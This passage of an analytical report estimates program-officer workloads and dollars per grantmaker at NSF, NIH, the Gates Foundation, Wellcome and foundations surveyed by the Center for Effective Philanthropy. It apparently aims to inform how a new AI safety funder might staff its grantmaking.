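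Dollar load is the least reliable column because it is calculated from NSF's appropriation, which also pays for the agency's running costs, its inspector general and the construction of major research facilities. It therefore overstates how much a typical officer awards.

The 2016 breakdown of funds allows a rough correction. That year, new standard grants, which commit the full amount at the start, took 41% of the money. New continuing grants took 10%, and later payments on continuing grants and supplements took 16%. If the shares were the same in 2024, these ordinary grants would total at most $6.1 billion, or $12 million per officer. New grants alone would total about $9 million per officer.

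At that rate, the average new NSF award in 2024 would be about $420,000, much of it covering several years' work. The average NIH award is about $550,000 for a single year. This difference largely explains why NIH's officers handle more dollars ($21 million each in 2023) while making fewer decisions. A funder that matched NSF's number of decisions per officer but made grants of NIH's size would handle far more dollars per officer than either agency, if its officers could keep up with the monitoring.

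All of this describes NSF before the 2025 staff cuts. In 2026 its chief management officer said the workforce was about 1,300, down 35% in a year, and called that "too low", according to the University of Illinois Chicago notice *NSF Plans to Boost Staffing, Halve Grant Solicitations*. That number covers all staff, so it doesn't show how many program officers remain.

### Panels and their members

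NSF held 1,882 panels in fiscal 2016, or nearly four per program officer. About 40% met in person and a quarter met entirely online. The rest had some members in the room and others on a call.

| Panels held in fiscal 2016 | Online | Mixed | In person | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panels | 466 | 675 | 741 | 1,882 |
| Proposals per panel | 14.5 | 30.7 | 30.7 | 26.7 |
| Members per panel | 5.7 | 9.9 | 9.2 | 8.6 |
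| Proposals per member | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.1 |

The last row is the number of proposals divided by the number of members. Each member reviews more proposals than that, because several members review each one. Proposals that went only to panels got an average of 3.5 written reviews, so a typical panel would produce about 93 reviews, or 11 per member. Members write fewer when ad hoc reviewers supply some of the reviews, and perhaps when the panel reviews preliminary proposals.

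An NSF panelist's load of eleven is about double the load per meeting at NIH, but NSF panelists serve less often than NIH's appointed members. NSF filled 16,187 panel seats in 2016 with 13,704 different people, so most served only once that year.

Panelists are a minority of NSF's reviewers. For proposals decided in fiscal 2016, about 34,200 people wrote reviews or sat on panels, and 59% of them were ad hoc reviewers only. A fifth had never reviewed for NSF before. There were about 68 reviewers per program officer, though many worked for more than one officer.

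There doesn't seem to be a more recent count of different panelists to compare with the 13,704. The closest figure is the about 50,000 advisers a year in NSF's 2024 proposal guide. The pool is unlikely to have grown by almost half since 2016 while proposals fell by a fifth, so this figure may be an older or looser count, or may include people more than once.

In 2007, NSF reported that reviewers were handling more proposals than before, and responses to its survey of applicants suggested that review quality might be suffering. More recently, FASEB reported that NSF has trouble recruiting reviewers in fields that are small or changing quickly. AI safety is both, so a funder in that field may struggle to find enough independent reviewers, even if it can pay them.

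### Reviewers' time

NSF received 187,829 reviews in fiscal 2024, or about 4.7 per proposal. In 1996, NSF put its yearly totals at 30,000 proposals and over 170,000 reviews, or nearly six per proposal. By 2016 the ratio had fallen to 3.6, counting proposals that had no outside review. Rissi's figures for 2021 give about four. It isn't clear why the ratio rose again by 2024, and NSF may have changed what it counts.

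The five hours per critique from NIH's 2000 survey may be too high for NSF. At that rate, a panelist with 11 reviews would need 55 hours to prepare. If NSF panelists spent 30 hours in total, as NIH's did, each review would take just under three hours. The calculation below uses both three and five hours.

It also needs to include the time spent in panel meetings. If panel seats fell in proportion to proposals after 2016, there were about 13,000 in 2024. NSF says panelists who travel are away for two or three days, so 16 hours of meeting time per seat is a reasonable guess, though probably too high for online panels.

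- Writing reviews: 187,829 × 3 to 5 hours = 563,000 to 939,000 hours
- Panel meetings: 13,000 seats × 16 hours = 208,000 hours
- Total: 771,000 to 1,147,000 hours ÷ 1,800 = roughly 430 to 640 FTE

With 506 program officers, that is 0.8 to 1.3 full-time reviewers per officer. The comparable figure at NIH, at five hours per critique, is 0.6 to 0.7. NSF officers each handle more proposals, so it makes sense that they draw on more outside labour.

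NSF covers its panelists' expenses and pays ad hoc reviewers nothing. At $100 an hour, the reviewers' time would cost between $77 million and $115 million a year. That is about $7,000 to $10,500 per new award, or around 2% of the average award estimated above. A funder with a similar success rate could afford to pay for review on this scale. If its success rate were lower, the cost per award would be higher, because it would pay for more reviews of rejected proposals for each award it made.

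Counting reviewers as well as program officers reduces NSF's appropriation per FTE from $17.9 million to between $8 million and $10 million. That still leaves out the staff who negotiate and pay the awards. If NSF had 1,300 employees after a 35% cut, it had about 2,000 before. Dividing the $9.06 billion appropriation by all 2,000, without any reviewers, gives a lower limit of $4.5 million per employee. Many of those employees run computer systems, deal with Congress or do other work that a small funder wouldn't need.

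### What NSF staff told the National Science Board

The National Science Board surveyed NSF staff as part of a three-year study of how NSF reviews proposals. Its slides on the study, *NSF Merit Review for a Changing Landscape* (2026), show that between 204 and 232 people answered each published question. The Board describes them only as NSF staff, so it isn't clear how many were program officers.

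Neither the slides nor the Board's two-page summary reports any answers about workload. The published questions are mostly about NSF's two criteria for judging proposals, intellectual merit (a project's potential to advance knowledge) and broader impacts (its potential to benefit society). According to the National Science Board, 96% of staff thought it was clear how to assess intellectual merit, but only 53% thought so for broader impacts. Also, 61% said they gave more weight to intellectual merit, 34% weighted the two equally and 5% gave more to broader impacts.

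These answers are only indirect evidence about workload. Staff probably take longer to apply a criterion that almost half of them find unclear, or else give it less attention, and the survey suggests that they give it less attention at least some of the time. Either way, the number of proposals per officer can't show how thoroughly officers assess each one.

Just over half of the staff agreed that NSF's reviewers come from a wide enough range of backgrounds and institutions, and about the same share said this of NSF's own staff. The Board wants more reviewers from industry and from regions and institutions that NSF draws on less. It also wants better records of how NSF builds its award portfolio, and consistent measures of what the awards achieve.

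The Board found that program directors are essential to the process and should have as much power as possible over decisions and portfolios. This fits how NSF already works, but it depends on program directors having time to use their judgement. Finding new kinds of reviewers and tracking results would take more of that time, and the summary and slides include no estimate of how much.

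## Gates and Wellcome: what published accounts show about staffing

Gates and Wellcome don't appear to publish a count of their program officers, and NSF has published one only for 2016. The two foundations' accounts and fact sheets give total spending and total staff, so the simplest ratio is spending per employee, which counts everyone from scientists to accountants. Estimating spending per program officer requires assuming what share of the staff do that job, and plausible assumptions can change the answer by a factor of three or more.

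### Gates: five totals for one year

The Gates Foundation's *Foundation Fact Sheet* lists 2,215 employees at the end of 2025. Which dollar figure to compare with that headcount is less obvious. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports a headline figure of $8.47 billion in charitable support, but $1.17 billion of that is the foundation's own operating costs. Its *Consolidated Financial Statements* list grants paid and new grants separately. Devex's *The top grantees of the Gates Foundation in 2025* gives a lower total for grants awarded, also based on the foundation's figures.

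| What the total covers, 2025 | Amount | Per employee |
|---|---|---|
| Grants, contracts and operating costs | $8.47B | $3.8M |
| Grants and charitable contracts | $7.30B | $3.3M |
| Grants paid | $6.53B | $2.9M |
| New and amended grants | $5.54B | $2.5M |
| Grants awarded, from Devex | $4.5B | $2.0M |

Gates paid out about $1 billion more in grants than it newly committed, which brought its outstanding grant obligations down from $8.5 billion to $7.5 billion. Counting commitments therefore makes Gates look less productive than counting payments does, the reverse of the fast-growing funder in the invented example. The figure for new and amended grants is probably higher than Devex's because it includes additions to older grants.

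For most purposes, $3.3 million per employee is the fairest of the five figures, because it leaves out the foundation's own costs but includes contracts, which staff also negotiate and oversee. It is below the $4.5 million per employee estimated for NSF. Neither the annual report nor the accounts give the number of grants made in a year or their median size, so the foundation's caseload can't be compared with those of the agencies.

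### How many of the 2,215 are program officers

The audited accounts include three subsidiaries: a medical research institute, an agricultural research company and a charity that raises money from other donors. The $1.17 billion of operating costs in the annual report matches the accounts only if you subtract the subsidiaries' costs, so the headcount probably leaves out their staff too.

Excluding its subsidiaries, Gates spent $723 million on pay and benefits in 2025, or about $326,000 per employee. According to the accounts, 73% of pay went to staff working on the global, US and other charitable programmes, 10% to programme support, and 17% to management and general administration.

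That 73% is best treated as an upper limit on the share of staff who are program officers. Programme teams presumably also employ assistants, analysts and technical specialists, and one of the foundation's programme areas is policy and advocacy. If programme staff earn more than the average employee, their share of headcount is smaller than their share of pay. The table therefore includes lower shares as well.

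| Assumed share of Gates staff | Program officers | Grants and contracts per officer | New and amended grants per officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 443 | $16.5M | $12.5M |
| 35% | 775 | $9.4M | $7.1M |
| 50% | 1,108 | $6.6M | $5.0M |
| 73% | 1,617 | $4.5M | $3.4M |

Gates would match NIH's $21 million per program officer only if fewer than one in six of its employees were program officers. That is possible, but the published accounts don't narrow down that share any further.

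### Large payments to intermediaries

Gates could not spend even this much per employee if its staff chose every project themselves. In 2025 it paid $304 million in core contributions to the Global Fund, which pools donors' money and makes its own grants to health programmes that fight AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria in poorer countries. That was more than Gates spent on either its K-12 education programme for US schools ($285 million) or its own HIV programme ($258 million).

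The foundation averages $3.3 million per employee, so the Global Fund contribution is equivalent to 92 employees' worth of funding. Managing it surely takes far fewer people, because the Global Fund's own staff assess the country programmes and track the money.

Polio ($749 million) and immunization ($474 million) are larger still. Much of that money probably also goes to big international organisations, though the annual report doesn't name the recipients. These two programmes and the Global Fund accounted for 21% of Gates's spending on grants and contracts. Excluding them but still counting all 2,215 employees reduces this spending from $3.3 million to $2.6 million per employee. The true figure for the rest of the foundation's work must be somewhat higher, since some employees work on polio and vaccines.

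The decision to fund a project can be made far from the original donor, as happened with the first vaccine for chikungunya, a disease spread by mosquitoes. In 2017, Gates, Wellcome and the governments of Germany, Japan and Norway launched the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) to speed up vaccine development. CEPI later paid for the chikungunya vaccine with the European Union and the company Valneva. In Wellcome's *Annual Report and Financial Statements* (2024), its chief executive calls Wellcome's role in the vaccine indirect. Staff at Wellcome and Gates had to judge whether CEPI was worth funding, and people at CEPI then had to judge the vaccine.

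An AI safety funder can raise its dollars per grantmaker in the same way, but only if a competent regranter exists and can use more money. If the funder has to set one up first, as CEPI's founders did, its own staff must do that work.

### Contractors and subsidiaries

Gates also buys work directly through charitable contracts, which came to $895 million in 2025, or $727 million without the subsidiaries. An average Gates employee costs $326,000 in pay and benefits. At that rate, $727 million would buy about 2,200 person-years, roughly a year's work by the foundation's whole staff. The real number is lower, because contracts must also cover equipment, travel and the contractors' overheads. Most of the people working under these contracts are probably carrying out projects, not helping to choose grants. But some may do analysis or project design that a program officer would do elsewhere, and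 the foundation's headcount doesn't include them.

Gates Philanthropy Partners, the subsidiary that raises money from other donors, is an extreme case. It made $82 million in grants in 2025 and had no payroll, so its grant dollars per employee can't be calculated. People employed elsewhere must be doing the work, presumably the foundation's own staff.

The other two subsidiaries together spent $77 million on pay. Their employees mostly do or manage research, so counting them as grant staff would be a mistake. But they probably save program officers some work, since a foundation with its own medical research institute doesn't have to find an outside group for every trial.

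### The cap on Gates's operating costs

In January 2026 the Gates Foundation's board approved a $9 billion budget for the year and, to stop operating costs from growing, capped them at $1.25 billion, or about 14% of the budget. According to Fortune (2026), the foundation will cut up to 500 of its 2,375 positions by 2030, including some unfilled ones. GeekWire reports that it will adjust the targets every year and keep hiring for roles it considers critical.

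Gates already spends close to the limit. Its operating costs were $1.05 billion in 2024, according to the Gates Foundation's *Annual Report 2024*, and rose from 13.1% of charitable support that year to 13.8% in 2025. NonProfit PRO's *Gates Foundation Sets Historic $9B Budget Ahead of 2045 Wind-Down* reports that they would have reached 18% by 2030 without the cap.

Gates plans to spend $9 billion a year for the next five years regardless of how markets perform, its chief executive, Mark Suzman, said in Fortune's *Gates Foundation doubles down on foreign aid as U.S. government largely withdraws* (2026). If it makes all 500 cuts and spends up to the cap, it will have 1,875 positions and $7.75 billion in grants and contracts, or $4.1 million per position. That is 27% more than the $3.3 million per position it would have with 2,375 positions. About 160 positions seem to have been vacant at the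 end of 2025, so the number of people could fall by closer to 340 than 500.

Whether program officers will have more to do depends on how Gates makes the cuts. It could remove administrative posts and leave caseloads as they are, or it could make fewer, larger grants. It is also giving its regional offices more responsibility. The Africa and India offices each became accountable for over 60% more spending in 2025 than the year before, so some work may move from program officers in Seattle to those in Nairobi.

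The Gates Foundation had just over 20 employees and a $1 billion budget in 2000, or nearly $50 million per employee, according to its *25th Anniversary Fact Sheet*. Since then, the budget has grown almost ninefold and the staff about a hundredfold. Some of the staff now do work that the early foundation hardly did, such as running offices on other continents. But the foundation was free to stay small and chose not to, which is a reason to doubt that a new funder's first few years show what its staff can handle permanently.

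### Wellcome: applications, awards and staff

Wellcome, a London foundation that funds health research from its investments, publishes the application and award counts that Gates's annual report lacks. It spent £1.92 billion on its charitable work in the year to September 2025, which it converts to around $2.5 billion, at about $1.30 to the pound. Spending was high that year. Wellcome plans to spend £16 billion over ten years, and its *Annual Financial Report* (2026) puts spending in the first three at £5.2 billion, an average of £1.7 billion a year.

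Wellcome (2026) says it employs more than 1,000 people, but the Charity Commission's *Wellcome Trust* register entry lists 2,377 employees for the year to September 2024. The larger figure probably covers the whole group, including Genome Research Limited, a subsidiary that runs a large genetics institute. Charitable spending is about $2.5 million per employee with 1,000 staff and $1.05 million with 2,377. The smaller staff count is better for assessing grantmaking, since most of the extra employees are presumably scientists and laboratory staff.

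Wellcome's *Grant funding data for 2024/25* covers two years of applications and awards. The table also shows the average award and charitable spending for each year.

| | 2023/24 | 2024/25 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 2,757 | 4,289 |
| New awards | 615 | 711 |
| Value of new awards | £1.5bn | £1.3bn |
| Average new award | £2.4M | £1.8M |
| Charitable spending | £1.58bn | £1.92bn |

The value of Wellcome's awards fell by 13% while its charitable spending rose by over 20%, so whether its staff became more or less productive depends on which measure is used. Neither figure is good evidence about productivity because, according to Wellcome, a few large awards and renewals strongly affect any one year's total.

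Applications to Wellcome rose by 56%. Wellcome reorganised its departments in 2024, putting about 65 people at risk of redundancy and creating a similar number of new roles. If its staff stayed about the same size afterwards, applications per person rose by roughly the same percentage. Part of that increase may be due to when funding rounds opened and closed.

Wellcome had 2,723 active grants at the end of September 2025, worth £7.3 billion in total. It had 3.8 times as many active grants as new awards that year, so its grants appear to last about four years on average, much like NIH's. The table shows these numbers per program officer if Wellcome has 1,000 employees. It starts with a smaller share of employees as program officers than the Gates table does, because Wellcome's staff also run a museum, a library and a £40 billion investment portfolio.

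| Assumed share of Wellcome staff | Program officers | Applications per officer | Active grants per officer | New awards per officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 43 | 27 | $17M |
| 20% | 200 | 21 | 14 | $8.5M |
| 35% | 350 | 12 | 8 | $4.8M |
| 50% | 500 | 9 | 5 | $3.4M |

All of these loads are slightly too high because Wellcome has more than 1,000 employees, but most are still far below the agencies' figures. Wellcome would need only about 84 program officers to match NIH's 51 applications per officer, and about 71 to match NIH's 38.5 awards per officer. Either Wellcome's officers each handle far fewer grants than NIH's, or fewer than one in ten of its employees is a program officer in NIH's sense. Wellcome could settle the question by publishing how many program officers it has.

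### The size of a Wellcome grant

Wellcome's grants look several times larger than NIH's mainly because Wellcome counts each grant's full value, while the NIH figure is annual. DevelopmentAid's *Top grantees and funding priorities of the Wellcome Trust* puts the average Discovery Award, one of Wellcome's large research grants, at £3.5 million over up to eight years. Over the full eight years, that is about $570,000 a year, close to the NIH average of $550,000 a year. A shorter award of the same total value would pay more each year.

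The average is also a poor guide to the typical grant when a few grants are very large. In September 2025, Oxford held £772 million of Wellcome's active funding, and the Wellcome Sanger Institute, a genetics institute run by Genome Research Limited, held £629 million. Wellcome's data don't show how many grants make up Sanger's total. If Sanger has only a handful, the average for everyone else is noticeably lower than the £2.7 million average for all active grants. Si (2026), in *Wellcome's top grantees in fiscal year 2024-2025*, counts 35 awards to University College London worth £71.4 million, an average of about £2 million each.

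Wellcome used to make more grants, and they were smaller. 360Giving's *The Wellcome Trust*, a database entry covering awards from October 2005 to September 2025, lists 19,331 grants worth £15.2 billion. That is an average of nearly 970 grants a year, compared with 711 in 2024/25, and about £790,000 per grant, less than half the 2024/25 figure. Inflation explains some of the increase in size, but Wellcome has also moved towards fewer, larger grants. That change alone could have raised its dollars per employee without anyone working faster.

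### Who decides at Wellcome

Wellcome's Board of Governors sets its long-term strategy and priorities. Most awards come from open competitions in which panels of outside experts assess the applications, a process that resembles NIH's. Wellcome makes a smaller number of awards after an internal assessment or to support major partnerships, which is closer to how other private foundations work.

Wellcome's competitive schemes funded about 10% of eligible applications in 2024/25. If nearly all 4,289 applications went to those schemes, they would have produced around 430 awards, and as many as 280 others would have come through the internal route. This estimate is rough because Wellcome decides some applications in a later year than it receives them, but it suggests that staff selected a good part of the portfolio on their own judgement, without a competition.

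Success rates also affect how much reading each award requires. UK-based applicants to Wellcome had a success rate of 14.2%, compared with about 5% for applicants elsewhere, so Wellcome assessed about seven applications per competitive award in the UK and about twenty per award abroad. A funder that opens its competitions worldwide should expect more work per grant.

Wellcome reports the percentage of its panel members who are women (51.5%), live outside the UK (31.8%) or are early or mid-career (59.4%), but not the number of members. It also doesn't break down applications by scheme, although Discovery Research accounted for £910 million of its £1.58 billion of charitable spending in 2023/24. The panels' workload can only be estimated from NIH's figures. If each application received three five-hour reviews, outside experts would have spent about 64,000 hours reviewing, or 36 FTE, plus time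 in meetings and interviews.

Even if doubled, the 36 FTE of outside review would be small compared with Wellcome's more than 1,000 employees. At NIH, by contrast, outside reviewers provide more labour than all the grants management staff. Wellcome's spending per employee therefore depends less than NIH's on unpaid or lightly paid outsiders, at least for choosing grants. It depends more on institutions such as Sanger, which receive large sums and decide internally which scientists to support. Wellcome Leap, another subsidiary, works through a network of more than 150 organisations.

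### One payment or 130 research awards

The $304 million that Gates paid the Global Fund in 2025 would cover about 130 research awards of Wellcome's average size, $2.4 million. The comparison only shows how much staff time each way of giving takes. Medicines and research are too different for it to show which is the better use of the money.

At a 10% success rate, a funder would need to assess about 1,300 applications to make 130 awards. Wellcome doesn't publish how long this takes, but NSF's workload gives a rough guide. An NSF officer handled about 97 full proposals in 2016 and managed perhaps 70 active awards. If officers spend half their time on each task, the applications would take 6.7 officer-years and monitoring 130 awards for four years would take another 3.7. The total is about 10 officer-years, and it would be 9 if officers spent 30% of their time on proposals or 12 if they spent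 70%.

At NIH's ratio of 131 awards per grants management employee, grants management adds four person-years over the life of the grants. At three reviews per application and five hours per review, outside experts add another 11. The table's figure for the Global Fund is based on the assumption that two people at Gates work on the contribution full time for a year, which may well be an overestimate.

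| | Global Fund contribution | 130 research awards |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals to assess | 1 | about 1,300 |
| Program officers | 1.5 person-years | 9 to 12 person-years |
| Grants management staff | 0.5 person-years | 4 person-years |
| Outside reviewers | none | 11 person-years |
| Dollars per person-year of the funder's own staff | $152M | $19M to $23M |

On these assumptions, one payment to an intermediary moves about seven times as much money per person-year of the funder's time as the research awards do. But the intermediary needs staff too. If 5% of the $304 million paid for running the Global Fund, that would be about $15 million, enough for 47 people at Gates's average cost per employee. If the comparison included those people, the research awards might move more money per person-year.

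The estimate for the research awards could easily be too low. These awards would make up 18% of the 711 awards Wellcome made in 2024/25, and 18% of Wellcome's staff is more than 180 people. Many of those people work on the museum, the investments or policy. But if even a fifth are program officers, the awards would take over 36 officer-years, compared with the about 10 that NSF's ratios suggest. A new funder that wants Wellcome's approach to research funding should budget for more staff than NSF's ratios suggest.

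### Individual workloads and results

Average dollars per employee is a poor measure of any one person's workload at these foundations. Gates spent $749 million on polio in 2025 and $25 million on tobacco control, and its accounts don't show how many people work on either.

The accounts also don't record how long staff spend on each grant or investment. In 2025 Gates made eleven new program-related investments, which are loans, share purchases and guarantees for charitable purposes. It paid out $133 million for such investments that year, about 2% of what it paid in grants. Negotiating a loan or valuing a company might take much longer than approving a grant of the same size.

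The same investments are among the few activities whose results appear in the accounts. Gates lost $138 million on them in 2025, net of gains and interest. This isn't a fair test of judgement, because the investments aren't mainly meant to make money, and a company can fail after producing a useful vaccine.

For ordinary grants, the published accounts show what the Gates Foundation spent but not the results, which the foundation itself may not have measured. In 2025 it spent $157 million on economic mobility in the United States. Fortune reports that the programme had a goal for people on low incomes, and that the foundation said it hadn't specifically assessed the programme's impact against that goal.

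## Surveys of foundations: caseloads and what grantees report

Several smaller foundations have published the staffing figures that Gates and Wellcome leave out, usually with the results of grantee surveys. The Center for Effective Philanthropy (CEP), an American nonprofit that advises funders, surveys a foundation's grantees and collects figures on its staff, and some foundations post the results online. These reports give dollars, applications and active grants per full-time member of program staff, along with grantees' ratings of the foundation. Readers can therefore check whether foundations with fewer grants per staff member get better ratings.

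### The Grantee Perception Report

Grantees seldom tell a funder what they think of it, as *Luck of the Draw* in the Stanford Social Innovation Review explains, so CEP created an anonymous survey called the Grantee Perception Report, which it has run since 2003. A funder commissions the survey and supplies a list of organisations whose grants were active in a given year. CEP asks them about the funder's responsiveness, understanding of their field and effect on their work, among other things, mostly on a scale from 1 to 7. It then compares the funder's average ratings with those of other funders.

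CEP's *The David and Lucile Packard Foundation 2025 Grantee Perception Report* (2026) draws on replies from 658 of 1,326 grantees and compares them with more than 60,000 responses from grantees of over 350 funders. The Commonwealth Fund, a smaller foundation focused on health care, got 104 replies from 181 grantees in 2021.

The funder reports its total giving, its staff in FTEs, the percentage who are program staff, and the share of its grants made by invitation only. CEP labels all of these figures as self-reported.

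Funders choose to commission the survey, so participants aren't a random sample of foundations and probably care more than most about what grantees think. They are also large enough to have staff for grantees to rate. The median participant gives $22 million a year and has 19 employees. Funders also decide whether to publish their reports, and those with embarrassing results have a reason not to.

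CEP depends on foundations for donations and commissions, and its 2017 donor list includes Ford and Packard. This dependence might affect how CEP words its conclusions but is unlikely to affect the staffing ratios.

### Reported workloads

The table combines Packard's figures with those in CEP's *Luminate 2023 Grantee Perception Report* (2023) and *Ford Foundation 2020 Grantee Perception Report* (2021). Luminate funds work on political participation and public debate. For the three foundations, the table gives the year of the survey, which mostly covered grants active the year before. For the comparison figures, it gives the year CEP produced the report.

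| Funder | Year | Dollars awarded per program staff FTE | Applications per program staff FTE | Active grants per program staff FTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packard | 2018 | $5.9M | 16 | 24 |
| Packard | 2020 | $5.1M | 13 | 46 |
| Packard | 2023 | $5.9M | 14 | 22 |
| Packard | 2025 | $5.9M | 14 | 40 |
| Ford | 2012 | $3.8M | 13 | 31 |
| Ford | 2014 | $4.9M | 14 | 31 |
| Ford | 2017 | $2.8M | 11 | 20 |
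| Ford | 2020 | $3.1M | 8 | 25 |
| Luminate | 2020 | $2.5M | 5 | 10 |
| Luminate | 2023 | $1.8M | 7 | 15 |
| Median funder | 2021 | $2.7M | 27 | 30 |
| Median funder | 2023 | $2.6M | 24 | 31 |
| Median funder | 2026 | $2.9M | 20 | 30 |
| 20 large funders chosen by Packard | 2026 | $4.3M | 8 | 22 |

The dollar column appears to be total giving divided by the number of program staff. Packard, for example, gave $343 million and had 149 employees, of whom 39%, or 58, were program staff, which comes to $5.9 million each. Program staff may include directors and assistants as well as program officers, so the amount per program officer could be higher.

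CEP takes the median of each column separately, so the median funder isn't an actual foundation. The medians also mix recent figures with old ones, because CEP's data go back more than a decade.

At the median funder, program staff have 30 active grants each, not far below the 38.5 funded awards per program officer at NIH. But each staff member awards about a seventh as much money, mainly because the grants are much smaller. The median grant is $124,000, typically spread over about two years, while the average NIH award is about $550,000 for one year.

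The staffing data also help estimate how many program officers Gates has. Program staff make up 45% of employees both at the median funder and in the group of large funders that Packard chose. At that share, Gates would have about 1,000 program staff, each responsible for $7.3 million of grants and contracts a year. The 45% share is a better guess than any of those assumed earlier, though Gates is many times larger than the other funders and may be organised differently.

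### Applications by invitation

NSF's program officers had about 97 full proposals each in 2016, compared with 20 applications per program staff member at CEP's median funder and 8 at the large funders that Packard chose as its comparison group. These foundations have few applications partly because they invite most of them. Packard and its comparison group each make 98% of their grants by invitation only, and the median funder makes 64% that way.

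Packard's 14 applications per person therefore exclude any searching its staff do before inviting applicants. Invitations may also partly explain why the median fell from 27 applications to 20. Between the 2023 and 2026 reports, the median share of grants made by invitation rose from 50% to 64%.

### A problem with the count of active grants

Packard's reported caseload almost doubled between 2023 and 2025, from 22 active grants per program staff member to 40, but an increase that large is hard to believe. The number of program staff hardly changed, so active grants would have had to rise from about 1,300 to 2,300. Yet the number of grantees that CEP surveyed fell slightly, from 1,379 to 1,326. Some grantees hold more than one grant, but it is unlikely that so many gained an extra one in two years.

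A change in how Packard counted seems more likely. Suppose each person makes 14 grants a year and each grant lasts two years, which is close to Packard's figures. That person has 28 active grants on any one date, but 42 that are active at some point during a year, because some end and others begin. Two employees filling in the same form could easily choose different methods.

Luminate's caseload figures have the same problem. Multiplying caseload by program staff gives about 220 active grants in 2020 and 460 in 2023, though CEP surveyed 178 grantees the first time and 172 the second. The dollar figures are more reliable because funders know how much they gave. Luminate gave $55 million in both years while its program staff grew from 22 to about 31, so dollars per program staff member fell by more than a quarter.

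### A random sample of program officers

A separate CEP survey avoids some of these problems because program officers answered it themselves. For *Benchmarking Program Officer Roles and Responsibilities*, Buteau, Glickman and colleagues (2017) randomly picked one program officer from each US foundation that gave at least $5 million a year and met their other criteria. They sent the survey to 311 program officers in July 2016, and 150 replied.

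The median officer had around 40 active grants. A quarter had 20 or fewer, and a quarter had 70 or more. About half worked at least 45 hours a week. The Grantee Perception Reports show a lower figure of 30 grants per program staff member. The two figures would be consistent if a quarter of program staff, such as assistants and directors, had no grants of their own.

Because the sample includes one officer per foundation, an officer at a foundation with two program officers was far more likely to be picked than one at a foundation with fifty. Officers whose foundations had used CEP's services were also slightly more likely to reply. Despite these biases, the sample is the best available evidence on individual caseloads at American foundations, and it shows that a caseload of 70 grants isn't unusual. One foundation leader and their program officer each had a caseload of at least 70, and the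 leader wrote in a response published by CEP that they planned to take a hard look at how they made grants.

### Caseload and grantees' ratings

Funders often ask CEP what caseload is best. Mei (2023) reports in *Staffing for Success* that CEP compared caseloads with ratings across its funders and found no clear link between caseload and the strength of relationships with grantees, including how responsive grantees found the staff. This surprised both CEP and the funders it works with.

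CEP defines the strength of a relationship as the average of five ratings: how fairly the funder treats the grantee, how comfortable the grantee feels raising a problem, how responsive the staff are, how clearly the funder explains its goals, and how consistent its communications are. A busy officer can do well on most of these, because treating people fairly takes little extra time and a clear website can explain the funder's goals to any number of grantees.

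Individual officers' caseloads show no clear pattern either. For *Relationships Matter* (2017), Buteau, Glickman and Leiwant interviewed 11 program officers whom grantees rated among the highest. Their caseloads ranged from 22 to 95 active grants, with a median of 37, close to the median in the random sample. Elizabeth Love at the Houston Endowment had 95, Emiko Ono at the Hewlett Foundation had 94, and Teresa Rivero at Gates had 30.

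These 11 officers show that good ratings are possible with almost 100 grants. The study doesn't give caseloads for officers with poor ratings, so we can't tell how likely good ratings are at that caseload. If most officers with 95 grants had unhappy grantees, Love and Ono would be exceptions worth studying, but their caseloads would be a poor guide to how many grants to give a new hire.

Ford's repeated surveys allow a comparison within one foundation.

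| Ford survey | Active grants per program staff FTE | Relationship rating (out of 7) | Grantees in contact at least monthly | Grantees whose main contact had changed in the past six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 31 | 5.92 | 35% | 23% |
| 2014 | 31 | 5.97 | 35% | 19% |
| 2017 | 20 | 5.94 | 28% | 24% |
| 2020 | 25 | 6.11 | 24% | 16% |

Between 2014 and 2017, Ford's caseload fell by about a third, but the rating hardly changed and grantees heard from their program officer less often. The caseload then rose by a quarter, and the rating improved. The earlier drop is probably not just a counting error, since dollars and applications per person fell too.

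Several other changes could explain the better rating in 2020. The Ford Foundation's *Closing the Feedback Loop* says Ford made a concerted effort from 2017 to act on years of critical feedback. Ford also shifted towards general support, which recipients can spend as they like. Over 80% of its grants now provide it, up from 30% in 2016, according to an article published by the Center for Effective Philanthropy. Grantees who get more flexible money may well rate the funder higher, whatever its staff do. Fewer grantees had also recently been assigned a new officer.

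### Why an effect might not show up

CEP's finding is weaker evidence against an effect of caseload than it first appears. Ratings vary little between funders. In the data for Ford's 2020 report, half of funders had a relationship rating between 6.03 and 6.37. An effect of a tenth of a point would matter in a range that narrow, but it would be hard to detect if funders' counts of active grants are as inconsistent as Packard's seem to be.

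Averages for a whole funder also don't show differences between its staff. Buteau and colleagues found that how a grantee rates its relationship with a foundation depends more on the program officer than on the foundation. Some foundations had one officer with ratings near the top of CEP's data and another at the bottom. If one of them had 20 grants and the other 80, the foundation's average caseload would be 50, and nobody could tell from that average whether caseload explained the difference in ratings.

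Funders also choose caseloads to suit their grants. A funder that makes simple renewals to organisations it knows well can give an officer 80 grants, while one that funds new organisations in an unfamiliar field might give an officer only 20. Both could get good ratings, so comparing them would show no link between caseload and ratings, even if the second officer would do badly with 80 grants. A better test would compare the individual caseloads and grantee ratings of officers who handle similar grants at the same foundation.

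### Help beyond the money

CEP did find a difference in how much useful help grantees received besides money, such as advice on strategy, introductions to other funders and assistance with measuring results. According to Mei, staff with fewer active relationships could provide more of the most useful combinations of this help. Such help takes more of an officer's time than answering emails, so an effect of caseload is more plausible here than for general ratings.

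Luminate fits this pattern. In 2023 it had 15 active grants per program staff member, half the median, and 84% of its grantees received some help beyond the money, compared with 58% at the average funder. CEP had only recently added this question, so the average covers fewer than 50 funders. Luminate's grantees who received no such help tended to rate it lower on several measures, including relationships, but there were only 18 of them.

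But fewer grants may not be the cause. Buteau and colleagues found that whether grantees get this kind of help depends more on the foundation than on the program officer. A foundation that decides to work closely with its grantees will probably both limit caseloads and pay for consultants and training. Cutting caseloads at a foundation without such a policy might free up staff time without getting grantees more of this help.

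### Fifteen funders of similar size

In another study, CEP examined how 15 American funders organise their staff. The study was for a client that expected its giving to grow to between $25 million and $40 million a year, so CEP chose funders that already gave that much and had high ratings from grantees. It analysed survey results and staffing data and interviewed some of the funders.

The number of program staff ranged from 3 to 14, and caseloads from under 25 grants to over 80. Mei doesn't report each funder's budget, but the budget range limits what the dollars per person could be. The funder with 3 program staff gave at least $8.3 million per person, and the one with 14 gave at most $2.9 million. Even among well-rated funders in a narrow budget range, dollars per person differed by a factor of about 2.9 or more.

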